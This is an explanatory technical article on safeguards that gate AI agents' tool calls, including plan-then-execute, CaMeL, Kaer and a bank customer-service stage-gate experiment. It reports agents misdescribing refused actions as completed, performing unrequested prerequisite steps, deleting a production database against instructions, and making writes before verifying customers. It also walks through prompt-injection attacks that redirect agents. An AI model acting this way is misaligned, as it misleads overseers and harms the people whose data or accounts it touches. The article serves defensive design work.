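# Staged execution and precondition gates for AI agents

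## How an agent acts, and where a gate can stand

Staged execution and precondition gates are two related safeguards for AI agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop. It chooses a tool call (a structured request to run a function, such as a database query, a shell command or a payment), receives the result, and repeats until it finishes the task. Staged execution divides the task into stages, each with its own permitted tools and its own condition for moving on. A precondition gate blocks a tool call until a check confirms some fact about the world or the run so far, such as that a backup exists, a customer has proved her identity, or a manager has signed.

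Staged execution and precondition gates exist because an agent can take actions that nobody can undo. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes one such gate, treats an unrecoverable action as a worse failure than a wrong answer, because later reasoning can't repair a mistake that has already reached the outside world.

### The loop

The model itself only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, puts it flatly: "The model never runs anything on its own." An ordinary program around the model, the runtime, does the running. One turn of the loop goes like this:

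1. The runtime sends the model the user's request, the conversation so far and a list of tools, with the arguments that each tool accepts.
2. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the fields of a call: an identifier, the name of the tool, and the input.
3. The runtime reads the call and runs the function.
4. The runtime sends the output back under the same identifier. If the function failed, an error flag goes with it.
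5. The model reads the result and proposes another call, or stops.

Most gates sit between the second step and the third, when the call has been requested but not executed. In *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, a working draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force and not a standard, Das (2026) argues that runtimes tend to execute whatever the model selects, which makes any policy applied earlier only advisory. The draft requires that the code that invokes the tool be unreachable when a check fails, so logging a refusal and then running the tool anyway does not comply.

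Developers cannot always place a gate between a proposed tool call and its execution. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer's program usually does not receive the call until the result is already there. The developer can choose not to enable such a tool, but cannot gate individual searches before they run.

### What the runtime can undo

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete inactive customer accounts from its production database, the live one the business runs on. A sensible agent would make five tool calls.

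| Call | Kind | Can the runtime undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the accounts | Read | Nothing to undo |
| Back them up | Write | Yes: remove the backup |
| Try the deletion on a copy | Write, to the copy only | Yes: discard the copy |
| Delete the accounts in production | Write | Only from a working backup |
| Notify the customers | Write | No |

A write call changes something outside the conversation, unlike a read call. An irreversible action is a write call whose effect the runtime cannot undo. The deletion in the fourth row is harder to classify because the same call with the same arguments can be undone only if a good backup was made earlier in the run.

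Labels on tools are therefore of limited use. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider declare whether the tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive or merely additive, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside parties. The defaults are suitably cautious, treating an unlabelled tool as writing, destructive, unsafe to repeat and able to reach outside parties. But the labels are only hints, and a dishonest server can declare a tool read-only and have it delete files. Also, none of the four labels marks an action as irreversible. For example, an email to ten thousand customers is arguably additive, but it can't be unsent.

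Reads carry some risk too. If the first query uses the wrong definition of "inactive", every later call will use the wrong list, and the backup and the rehearsal will both succeed without revealing the error. A read can also bring in text from an attacker that contains instructions for the model.

Irreversible calls seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public interface and classified 0.8% of actions as irreversible. Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the session, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the figure is a rough estimate for one provider's traffic.

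### The parts of a gate

A gate has a condition, evidence that the condition is met, and a mechanism that enforces it. For the deletion, the condition might be that a backup contains every account on the list. The evidence could be the agent's statement that it made the backup, or the backup system's record with a count of the accounts saved. The mechanism is whatever stops the deletion when the evidence is missing.

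A gate's condition is often simple enough to check with a few lines of code. Checking whether a letter went out within three days, for example, only requires comparing two dates. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) builds its gates from short Python functions that look at the call's arguments and the state of the database. Some conditions can't easily be checked this way, and the developer then has to use a second model as a judge. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) notes that every condition is checked by either code or a judge, and that code takes microseconds while a judge takes seconds and a model call.

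A gate most easily becomes ineffective through the evidence it relies on. The preconditions in *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) check authoritative state, such as whether the user has logged in with the right permissions, instead of free text, so rewording can't bypass them. This works as long as the agent can't change the record itself. If the agent can tick the box marked "backup complete", the gate still depends on the agent's own claim.

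*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes runtime guardrails that block a proposed action, rewrite it, or escalate it to someone else. A block also has to be returned to the model as the result of the action, or the agent may carry on as though the action had been carried out. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) found that an agent running on a small model described 70 of 86 actions refused by their gate as completed work. When the model received a notice in the same turn, the agent described none of 89 refused actions that way.

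The mechanism must also cover every route to the same effect. A gate on the deletion tool protects little if the agent has a shell that can reach the database. Lists of forbidden commands are a weak way to do this. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

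Engineers used gates long before language models existed. A safety interlock allows one part of a machine to move only when another part is in a given state. The European Union's Machinery Regulation generally forbids walk-behind machines that let the driver start a rotary tool while the reverse control is engaged. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2024). ISO (2021) is a draft standard for interlocks on protective guards. Preconditions have a separate history in classical AI planning, above all in STRIPS, the robot planner of Fikes and Nilsson (1971). Nilsson and Fikes (1970) describe each action by its name, preconditions and effects. For instance, the robot may push an object from a place only if both the robot and the object are there. STRIPS checked these preconditions against its own model of the world during planning, and separate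 routines moved the robot. An interlock acts on the machine itself, at the moment of movement. A gate for an agent needs conditions as expressive as those of STRIPS, but it must apply them when the agent acts, as an interlock does.

### Asking the model, or checking in the runtime

A developer can also write the condition into the prompt, for example "never delete anything without a backup." Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. A prompt can hold any rule, including vague ones that no program could check, and adding one takes a single sentence. But the sentence only makes the agent more likely to comply. Adding more rules also makes each one less likely to be followed. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) describes a set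 of more than twenty instructions, some of which the model no longer follows by the fifth step.

Many programs still ask a model to follow a constraint without checking that it did. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of how agent programs constrain their calls to models, found that the programs enforce 78% of all their constraints in code. But of the constraints in the prompt, 67% are never verified afterwards. These include 268 constraints, across 27 systems, that code could have checked, such as a limit on the length of a list.

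Zhang and colleagues tested how much enforcement adds by holding the model and task fixed and varying how the record of finished, blocked and cancelled steps reached the agent. The task was a simulated procurement project of ten steps. Over 44 turns, the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps again without asking for a repeat. An episode counted as a success only if the agent carried out every required step exactly once and did nothing else. Qwen3-235B, an open model, running without step-by-step reasoning, succeeded in 38% of episodes with only the conversation, 55% with an accurate checklist, 84% with an explicit instruction each turn, and 98% with a gate that rejected wrong steps. In one episode, the agent noted that the checklist already marked a step as done but still repeated it.

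The 98% says little about the agent, because a policy that attempts every requested step and remembers nothing scores 99% or better behind the same gate, which keeps track of the steps for it. The gate's advantage also shrinks as models improve. With reasoning switched on, the same Qwen model reached 80% from the bare conversation and 95% with the gate, and the difference between telling the model and enforcing with the gate was no longer significant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model also run with reasoning, got 16 of 32 episodes right, and all 32 when the researchers added a sentence to the brief saying that each step happens once.

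A good model given a clear instruction mostly complies, which is adequate for a purchase order but less so for a production database. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports that an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro made 4.3% of its write calls before the required verification, and none of 467 once a gate was added. Rashidi argues that a perfectly aligned model can still do something dangerous if the surrounding system permits it, and that an attacker who has hijacked the model gains nothing if the execution layer blocks the action. Rules that no program can decide, such as Baracaldo's example of avoiding flattery, stay in the prompt, but a program can check whether a backup was made before a deletion, so that rule belongs in a gate.

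### Four places for a gate

A gate placed before the runtime accepts the agent's plan can inspect the whole intended sequence of calls, but none of their results. In the example, it can check that a backup comes before the deletion, but not whether the search will return forty accounts or forty thousand.

A gate between stages can inspect everything the finished stage produced before the agent gets the next set of tools. This is the natural point to compare the number of accounts in the backup with the number on the list.

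At each tool call, a gate can inspect the exact tool and arguments, the current state of the world and the trace (the ordered record of calls and results so far), but not what the agent will do next. It can catch an attempt to delete an account that is missing from the backup, but it can also allow a series of calls that are each acceptable but together produce a result nobody wanted.

The last place a gate can stand is just before the runtime releases the effects. If the runtime has prepared the changes without making them durable or visible to others, the gate can inspect the complete, final result. In the accounts example, it can inspect the full set of deletions and the text of the emails while the customers are still in the database and the emails are still in a queue.

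*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) adds verification after execution, which inspects traces and side effects for debugging, audit and recovery. This verification comes too late to be a gate for irreversible actions.

### Missed blocks and false blocks

A gate can fail by letting a harmful action through (a missed block) or by stopping a harmless one (a false block). The gate on the deletion would produce a missed block if it accepted an empty backup file, and a false block if it refused a sound deletion because the backup system reported its count an hour late.

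The two rates can differ greatly within one system. *NOMOS* (2026) cites figures for AgentSpec, a system that enforces written rules while an agent runs. Rules that a language model wrote for embodied agents, such as household robots, had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. If those terms have their usual meaning, about 4% of what the rules flagged was harmless, while about 29% of the dangerous cases got past, which a review of the alarms alone would not reveal.

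Zhang and colleagues ran into both errors, a gate that was too loose and one that was too strict. In a version of their test with real tools, a smaller model was asked for a step that was still blocked. It carried out the missing prerequisites, which nobody had asked for, and then the step. The gate admitted every call because each was permissible by the time the agent made it. A stricter gate that also compared each call with the user's request stopped this. On PM-Bench, a benchmark where the agent has to recognise from free text when the moment for a task has come, a gate that relied on a model to judge that moment refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of them correct. Success fell to 55%, compared with 63% without a gate.

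Wrongly blocking the deletion causes a delay and perhaps annoys an engineer, while wrongly allowing it may mean losing the accounts. That is a reason to block doubtful calls, but doing so everywhere causes many needless interruptions. By Anthropic's rough figure, about eight in a thousand tool calls are irreversible. A gate on all thousand that wrongly stops 2% of the harmless ones will interrupt the agent about twenty times, to guard against eight calls that are probably fine too. Gating only those eight avoids nearly all of these interruptions, but the runtime then has to identify them, and for a call like the deletion that depends on whether the backup worked.

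## Fixing the plan before any tool is used

Anyone who can put text into a tool's result can influence what an ordinary agent does next. Plan-then-execute removes much of that influence by having a model, called the planner, write the full list of steps before any tool runs. The planner works from the user's request and the tool descriptions, and a gate can check its list while there is still nothing to undo.

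Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, a guide for developers, split the work between three components:

1. The planner turns the request into a structured list, for example with a description and a tool for each step.
2. The verifier checks the list. It may be a person, a second model or a set of rules.
3. The executor carries out the steps in order. A small, cheap model or ordinary code can often do this, because the planner has already made the hard decisions.

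The verifier is optional in this scheme, but Del Rosario and colleagues want an expert to approve the plan in high-stakes work, though they warn that people also approve bad plans that look convincing. Planning up front also makes the user wait for the first action. They cite an estimate of 3,000 to 4,500 tokens for planning a complex task.

### One tool per step

If a plan names the tool for each step, the runtime can withhold all the others. Del Rosario and colleagues give a working example in LangGraph, a library for building agents as graphs of connected functions. The user asks for the weather in San Francisco and the product of 100 and 5, with both answers saved to a file. The planner runs on GPT-4o and must choose exactly one tool for each step from a web search, a calculator and a file writer. For each step, the executor function then creates a temporary agent on a smaller model and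 gives it only the named tool. The agent that reads a web page therefore can't follow an instruction on that page to write to disk, because it has no tool for writing.

The example restricts each agent's tools much more than the information it receives. Each temporary agent's prompt includes the results of all earlier steps, so the text of a malicious web page still reaches the agent that has the file-writing tool. That agent can't send an email, but it could write the wrong content or overwrite a different file. It can also call its one tool several times, because it runs its own loop. In the deletion task, the equivalent would be an agent that has the deletion tool and reads whatever the search returned.

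### Which text may cause an action

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) addresses prompt injection, in which a model treats text planted in its data as an instruction. Training and filters make such attacks harder but can't guarantee that a model will resist every one. The paper therefore proposes designing systems on the assumption that the model may be fooled. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions." This restriction means that the agent can no longer do arbitrary tasks.

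In the simplest of the six patterns, the model chooses from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results. Text injected into a result therefore can't influence the model, but the model also can't use one result to decide on the next action. The other five patterns divide the work into stages and limit the model less.

| Pattern | Stages | What injected text can still do | What the agent gives up |
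|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists the calls, then reads data | Change the content of planned calls | Adding a step in response to a result |
| Map-reduce | Isolated models each read one document and return a restricted answer, then the system combines the answers | Get its own document misjudged | Comparing documents while reading them |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and holds the tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the data | Change the values that the quarantined model returns | Planning that depends on reading the data |
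| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the data | Change values, and so which branch runs | Any action that the program doesn't contain |
| Context minimisation | The model turns the request into a query, and the system deletes the request before the model answers | Influence the query | Answers that depend on the wording of the request |

Map-reduce can greatly limit what an attacker can do. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. An isolated model reads each file and returns only yes or no. An attacker who plants a malicious file can at most get it classed as an invoice, which a fake invoice would also achieve.

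In the dual LLM pattern, the privileged model refers to the other model's answers by variable name, without reading them. It can write "send the email to the address stored in this variable", and ordinary software fills in the address when the call runs. Unlike the other patterns, context minimisation deals with attacks in the user's own prompt, such as a customer trying to talk a sales chatbot into a discount.

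### CaMeL and what it guarantees

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual LLM pattern with code-then-execute. The privileged model writes a program in what *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes as a restricted subset of Python. For the deletion task, the program might look like this:

```
accounts = find_accounts(inactive_days=365)
backup = back_up(accounts)
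trial = delete_on_copy(accounts)
if backup.ok and trial.ok:
    delete_in_production(accounts)
    notify(accounts)
```

An interpreter runs the program, calls the quarantined model when untrusted text needs processing, and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can also check those values against a policy, such as one that allows private data to go only to people with permission to read it.

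*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee, control-flow integrity, as keeping the run within a program set by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which existing branch the program takes, but can't add a branch or a tool call. The guarantee assumes that the request and the tool descriptions contain no text from an attacker, so it fails if a user pastes such text into the request.

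Peters-Gill and colleagues then found that the guarantee fails when one CaMeL agent delegates to another. They asked a system of three such agents to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent kept that text from its own planner, but it pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. The second agent treated this as a user's instruction, so it also planned an email to the attacker.

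Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on MultiAgentDojo, a version of the AgentDojo security benchmark in which an orchestrating agent delegates to specialists. Each model faced 949 attacks in each configuration, and the figures are the share of these attacks that succeeded.

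| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered success by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

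Almost all of the drop from 12.9% comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, so on this benchmark CaMeL adds overhead without making it safer. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large competition in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every frontier model tested. For a strong model, the reason to use CaMeL is to guard against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. CaMeL's implementation also has a known flaw, which multi-CaMeL inherits. The interpreter can treat a value as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition.

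### The right steps on the wrong accounts

Both versions of CaMeL ran these tests with all data policies switched off, so the figures measure only control-flow protection. This matters a great deal for the deletion task.

Suppose the search tool passes each account's free-text notes to a quarantined model to help decide whether the account is inactive. Someone has added a line to one customer's notes claiming that every account at a rival firm is closed. The quarantined model treats this as true and adds forty active accounts to the list. The program then backs up those accounts, deletes them from the copy without any trouble, deletes them in production and emails the customers. Control-flow integrity has held, because the program made exactly the approved calls in the approved order, but the paying customers have still lost their accounts. The company can restore the accounts from the backup,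 but it can't take back the emails.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the same limit in their example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. The plan fixes the recipient, but a prompt injection in the calendar can rewrite the body of the email.

A list can also be corrupted without an attacker. In several of the AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the exact machine or dates requested, so it returned data for a close match. The agent that had asked for the data was already following a finished program and could carry on without noticing the swap. A search that silently falls back from twelve months of inactivity to six would corrupt the list of customer accounts in the same way.

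CaMeL's policies can close part of this gap, but someone has to write them, and *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) shows how easy it is to get one wrong. A CaMeL policy for payments roughly requires that the recipient come from the user. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the policy blocks the payment because the payee's details are in the email. The policy also allows an attack when a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online. A malicious page can raise the amount, since the policy restricts only the recipient.

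For the deletion, a rule that account numbers must come from the user would stop the task, because the user doesn't know them. Map-reduce would work better. An isolated model would read each customer's notes and could return only "active" or "inactive" for that customer, so a line planted in one customer's notes could affect only one account rather than forty.

### When the world doesn't match the plan

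The main objection to fixing a plan is that the planner has to write it before knowing what the tools will return. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, which reports that the address in the plan has been replaced by a new one. An ordinary agent would look up the new address, while an agent tied to its plan may repeat the failed call forever. Debugging is even harder to plan, because each failed test determines which file to open next, so nobody can list the files in advance.

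Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that, in practice, most of the tasks that failed under CaMeL and multi-CaMeL did so because the program fixed its steps before reading the data. The usual benchmarks probably understate this problem, because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy, according to a count cited by Xiang and colleagues.

The planner can add branches for whatever might go wrong. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, took this nearly to its limit with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner never sees the screen. It writes one large program that observes the screen, checks a guess about what is on it, and acts accordingly. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each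 plan was fallbacks that went unused in a given run.

Fixing the plan in advance worked better than one might expect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an ordinary agent, had completed 109 OSWorld benchmark tasks that a program could grade. With the planner isolated, Claude completed 57% of them if any of five attempts counted, and 28% on a single attempt. The headline figure of 57% applies only if something can pick out the successful attempt. An agent that deletes live accounts gets one attempt, so 28% is the relevant figure. Better planners should help, since the choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of model reading the screen.

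More branches also give an attacker more paths to choose from. Foerster and colleagues hid a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already had a routine for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site without leaving the plan. An attacker who could influence the value of `backup.ok` could steer the deletion program in the same way.

Some designs leave the agent free to adapt and use the plan only for comparison. In *PlanGuard* (2026), an isolated planner receives the user's request and the tool definitions and produces a set of expected calls. The runtime blocks any call to a tool outside the set, while a second model judges calls that use an expected tool with unexpected arguments. The check ignores the order of calls, so a deletion before the backup would pass. In *ActGuard* (2026), the agent predicts plausible next tools at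 each step instead of predicting the whole run, and an audit compares the next call with that prediction. A surprising call is treated as suspicious but isn't automatically blocked. This handles surprises well but loses the guarantee of a fixed plan.

### Replanning, and checking again

The alternative is to let the agent write a new plan when the old one fails. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a version in which a model receives the objective, the original plan and the results of every step so far, then decides whether to continue, change the plan or stop. But those results contain the untrusted text that the original planner never received, so an attacker can use that text to influence the new plan.

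Approval of the first plan can't carry over to its replacement. For example, the backup might fail with an error message claiming that the backup service has closed and the job should proceed without it. The replanner then drops the backup and moves straight to the deletion. If the gate ran only at the start, it approved a plan with a backup, and the runtime is now executing one without it. This can happen even without an attacker, since a model trying to finish its task might drop a failing step on its own.

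A revised plan can be hard to check. In the billing example, a program can easily detect that one address has replaced another, but it can't easily determine whether the new address is the official successor or a risky new source of data. Xiang and colleagues would let a model decide, but only if it receives a structured description of the proposed change and none of the raw text that prompted it. A model that reads the web page can be misled by the same injection as the agent.

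Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, built a system that restricts both what the replanner learns and what it may change. They considered two easier options and rejected them. A policy broad enough to cover every possible change of plan permits almost anything, and a policy that a model rewrites after each step lets an attacker's text shape the policy. In Kaer, replanning goes like this:

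1. An agent that can't finish its step picks a reason from a fixed list, such as "endpoint access denied" or "input artifact absent". The planner receives the reason and nothing that the agent wrote.
2. The planner proposes a repair using seven operations. It can rerun a step, reword it, change its permissions, give it to another agent, insert a step, remove one, or change which earlier results a step receives. It can't touch completed steps.
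3. An orchestrating program applies the repair to a copy of the plan and runs the same checks as on the original. Each step may use only capabilities that its agent has and the task allows, and results may flow only to permitted agents. Every step except the last must also produce something that a later step uses.
4. If the repair needs a capability outside the task's policy, the user has to approve it. After a fixed number of failures the task ends.

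They tested Kaer on 14 tasks that require a change of plan, with one malicious agent in the team pursuing 14 different goals. They compared it with ControlValve, which fixes the permitted sequences of agents in advance, and with Magentic-One, which has no defence.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked: Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% |
| Attacks blocked: ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% |
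| Attacks blocked: Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% |
| Tasks finished without an attacker: Kaer | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks finished without an attacker: ControlValve | 54.3% | 34.3% |

Kaer beat the more rigid system on both safety and finished work, so replanning under a repeated check doesn't have to sacrifice safety to get more done. The benchmark is small, though, and its designers chose tasks on which a fixed plan does badly. Most of the attacks that still succeeded came through results that nobody had verified, as with the corrupted account list. When Mallick and colleagues added a model to check each agent's output, the share of blocked attacks rose from about 87% to 96.8% on both models tested.

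Repeating the check helps only if it contains the right conditions. Kaer's conditions cover who may do what and where results may go, but not whether a backup comes before a deletion, so a repair that removed the backup step could satisfy all of them. To prevent this, a developer would have to add a rule requiring a backup before a deletion, and apply it to the completed and new steps together. Otherwise the gate would block a revised plan containing only the deletion and the emails, even though a good backup already exists. The gate would also have to detect when a revised plan repeats the search, because the old backup may not cover the new list.

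## Opening tools by stage, or checking a condition at every call

A gate that runs during the task, unlike a gate on the plan, can check whether the backup worked. Developers build such gates in two ways. A stage gate gives the agent only the tools for the current stage. A call-level gate leaves every tool available but blocks a write call until the call's precondition holds.

For the deletion task, a stage gate might look like this:

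```
TOOLS = {
    "search":  [find_accounts],
    "prepare": [back_up, delete_on_copy],
    "delete":  [delete_in_production],
    "notify":  [notify],
}

while not finished:
    stage = next_stage(stage, trace)
    call = model(trace, tools=TOOLS[stage])
    trace.append(run(call))
```

A call-level gate for the same task has no stages:

```
while not finished:
    call = model(trace, tools=ALL_TOOLS)
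    if call.tool == delete_in_production and not backed_up(call.accounts):
        trace.append("Refused: back up these accounts first.")
    else:
        trace.append(run(call))
```

With the stage gate, safety depends on `next_stage`. If that function moves to the deletion stage too early, the agent gets the deletion tool without having made a backup. If it moves to the wrong stage, the agent loses tools it needs. The call-level gate doesn't use stages, but someone has to write `backed_up` and attach it to every tool that can delete accounts.

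The stage gate also chooses the available tools before the model writes a call, so it can't check which account the call names. Once the agent has backed up forty accounts, the deletion tool becomes available, and the agent can use it on a forty-first account that has no backup. The call-level gate would refuse that call.

Several agent frameworks already support call-level gates. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists hooks in Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain and CrewAI that run before a tool does and make the framework wait for a decision.

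### The banking experiment

Researchers at Singapore Management University compared the two designs in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*. Their agents handled customer service for a simulated bank, with another model playing the customer, on 97 tasks from the τ-Knowledge benchmark. The bank has 698 documents on its products and procedures, and the agent learns about many of its tools only by reading these documents. An average task takes nine or ten tool calls. The agent succeeds only if it makes every required call and leaves the database in exactly the right state.

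The precondition was that the agent must verify the customer's identity before making any write call. The researchers tested three agents:

- The baseline had all the tools and the bank's policy in its prompt.
- A second agent also had about 4,600 tokens of written instructions, covering the bank's procedures, the order of steps and how to search the documents.
- The stage-gated agent moved through greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation. Ordinary code chose the stage, and the model received only that stage's tools.

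Each agent ran on five models under two conditions. In one, the researchers supplied exactly the documents the task required, and in the other, the agent had to find them with a search that matches texts by meaning. Each task ran once per combination, and DeepSeek-v4-Pro always played the customer. The last three columns show the share of tasks in which the agent made at least one write call before verification.

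| Model | Documents | Success: baseline | Success: instructions | Success: stage gate | Unauthorised write: baseline | Unauthorised write: instructions | Unauthorised write: stage gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Supplied | 46.2% | 48.4% | 20.0% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Supplied | 52.7% | 49.5% | 38.8% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Supplied | 28.1% | 28.1% | 14.7% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
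| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Supplied | 25.0% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 41.7% | 15.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | Supplied | 20.8% | 17.7% | 18.8% | 10.4% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Searched | 21.1% | 20.0% | 7.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Searched | 14.7% | 18.9% | 13.7% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Searched | 5.2% | 10.4% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Searched | 6.2% | 6.2% | 4.2% | 12.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
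| Qwen3.5-Flash | Searched | 7.3% | 14.6% | 9.4% | 14.6% | 3.1% | 13.5% |

With the documents supplied, the stage gate significantly lowered success on every model except Qwen, by 14 to 27 points. When the agents had to search, most had success rates too low to fall much further, and only the drop on DeepSeek-v4-Pro was significant. The stage gate also lowered the share of write calls with correct arguments in nine of the ten conditions.

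It reliably reduced unauthorised writes only on Haiku. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash with search, it added them to six tasks and removed them from none.

Even on Haiku, the written instructions were arguably the better choice. With documents supplied, they reduced the share of tasks with an unauthorised write about as much as the stage gate did, and task success fell less. The unauthorised share of write calls fell from 43.3% to 12.5% with the instructions and to 27.6% with the stage gate.

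The instructions made no overall difference to success. They tended to lower it when the agent already had the right documents and raise it when the agent had to search, probably because they supplied procedures the search had missed.

### Why the stage gate failed

The researchers had called their mechanism a verification gate, but it controlled the stage rather than the write. Its central rule was roughly this:

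```
if stage == "EXECUTION" and not verified:
    stage = "VERIFICATION"
```

This rule applies only when the code has placed the agent in the execution stage. The researchers found that if the agent was assigned the wrong stage, a write call could go through without anything checking `verified`.

Suppose a customer asks which credit card has the best rewards. The code treats this as a request for information and moves the agent to an advisory stage, which skips identity verification. The customer then asks to apply. If the conversation is still in the advisory stage when the model calls the application tool, the identity check never runs, and the bank opens an application for someone it hasn't identified.

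A wrong stage also causes false blocks, because the agent loses the tools for the work it should be doing. The published code has one likely source of these blocks. It keeps a queue of the customer's requests and removes one after each successful tool call in the execution stage. When the queue is empty, the agent moves on to confirmation. But a single request can take several calls, so if a customer makes two requests, the agent could empty the queue before finishing the first.

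The stage-gated agents also got stuck more often. With documents supplied, the stage-gated agent on DeepSeek-v4-Pro made four or more consecutive failed calls to the same tool in 6.7% of tasks, compared with 1.1% for the baseline.

The experiment doesn't show that every stage gate fails in this way. The researchers combined their stage gate with the request queue, retry limits and a rule about when the model must answer in text, and any of these could have lowered success. A stricter stage gate could also block every early write if the agent could enter the execution stage only after a recorded verification and the runtime rejected every write call outside that stage. But the runtime would then be checking every write call, as a call-level gate does.

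### The same condition at the write call

The researchers next added one rule to the baseline agent, which had all its tools and no stages. If the model proposed a write call before a successful verification, the runtime replaced the call with a request to verify the customer. They tested this on DeepSeek-v4-Pro with the documents supplied.

| Agent | Tasks with an unauthorised write | Success | Cost per task |
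|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.0091 |
| Stage gate | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.0155 |
| Call-level gate | 0% (0 of 467 write calls) | 49.0% | $0.0224 |

The rule makes an early write impossible, so the zero count isn't really a finding. The test did show that the agent could carry on after a refusal, since success didn't fall. The small rise in success is within the noise. When the researchers repeated some of the DeepSeek-v4-Pro runs, the results differed by up to about three tasks.

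DeepSeek-v4-Pro was also an easy case, because its 4.3% was only four of 93 tasks and the gate had little to correct. Haiku made an unauthorised write in 40 of 96 tasks, so a call-level gate would have to interrupt it far more often. Nobody has tested whether Haiku would then verify the customer and continue, or keep trying the same call.

The cost increase is harder to explain. The researchers attribute it to longer conversations, because the agent has to verify the customer before it can write. If only four tasks needed that correction, each would have had to cost about 32 cents extra, which is about 35 times the price of an average task. The costs include discounts for text that the provider has cached, so some of the difference may come from caching rather than from the gate, and a single run isn't enough to separate the two.

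The gate is also only as reliable as the verification tool. If that tool accepts whatever details the agent enters, the agent can open the gate without asking the customer anything.

The choice of which calls to gate matters too. The researchers' list of write calls includes transferring the customer to a human employee, so some of the violations they counted may have been harmless. Gating every call on the list would also prevent a customer who can't pass verification from reaching a person who could help.

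### How far the result carries

The researchers tested the call-level gate on one model in one domain, and the violation rates depend partly on which model plays the customer. The baseline agent on Qwen3.5-Flash made unauthorised writes in 32.0% of tasks when GPT-4o-mini played the customer and in 10.4% when DeepSeek-v4-Pro did, with the same tasks and supplied documents. The researchers' explanation is that a weaker simulated customer does less to move the identity check along, so more conversations reach a write without one. In their first measurement, the written instructions had seemed to fix a serious problem on Qwen with documents supplied, but the improvement disappeared when they changed the customer model.

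A low rate can also mean that the agent barely acts. Three small open models averaged about 0.5 write calls per task or fewer, while the larger models averaged at least 3.5. In one task, Gemma-4 looked up the same customer 27 times and did nothing else.

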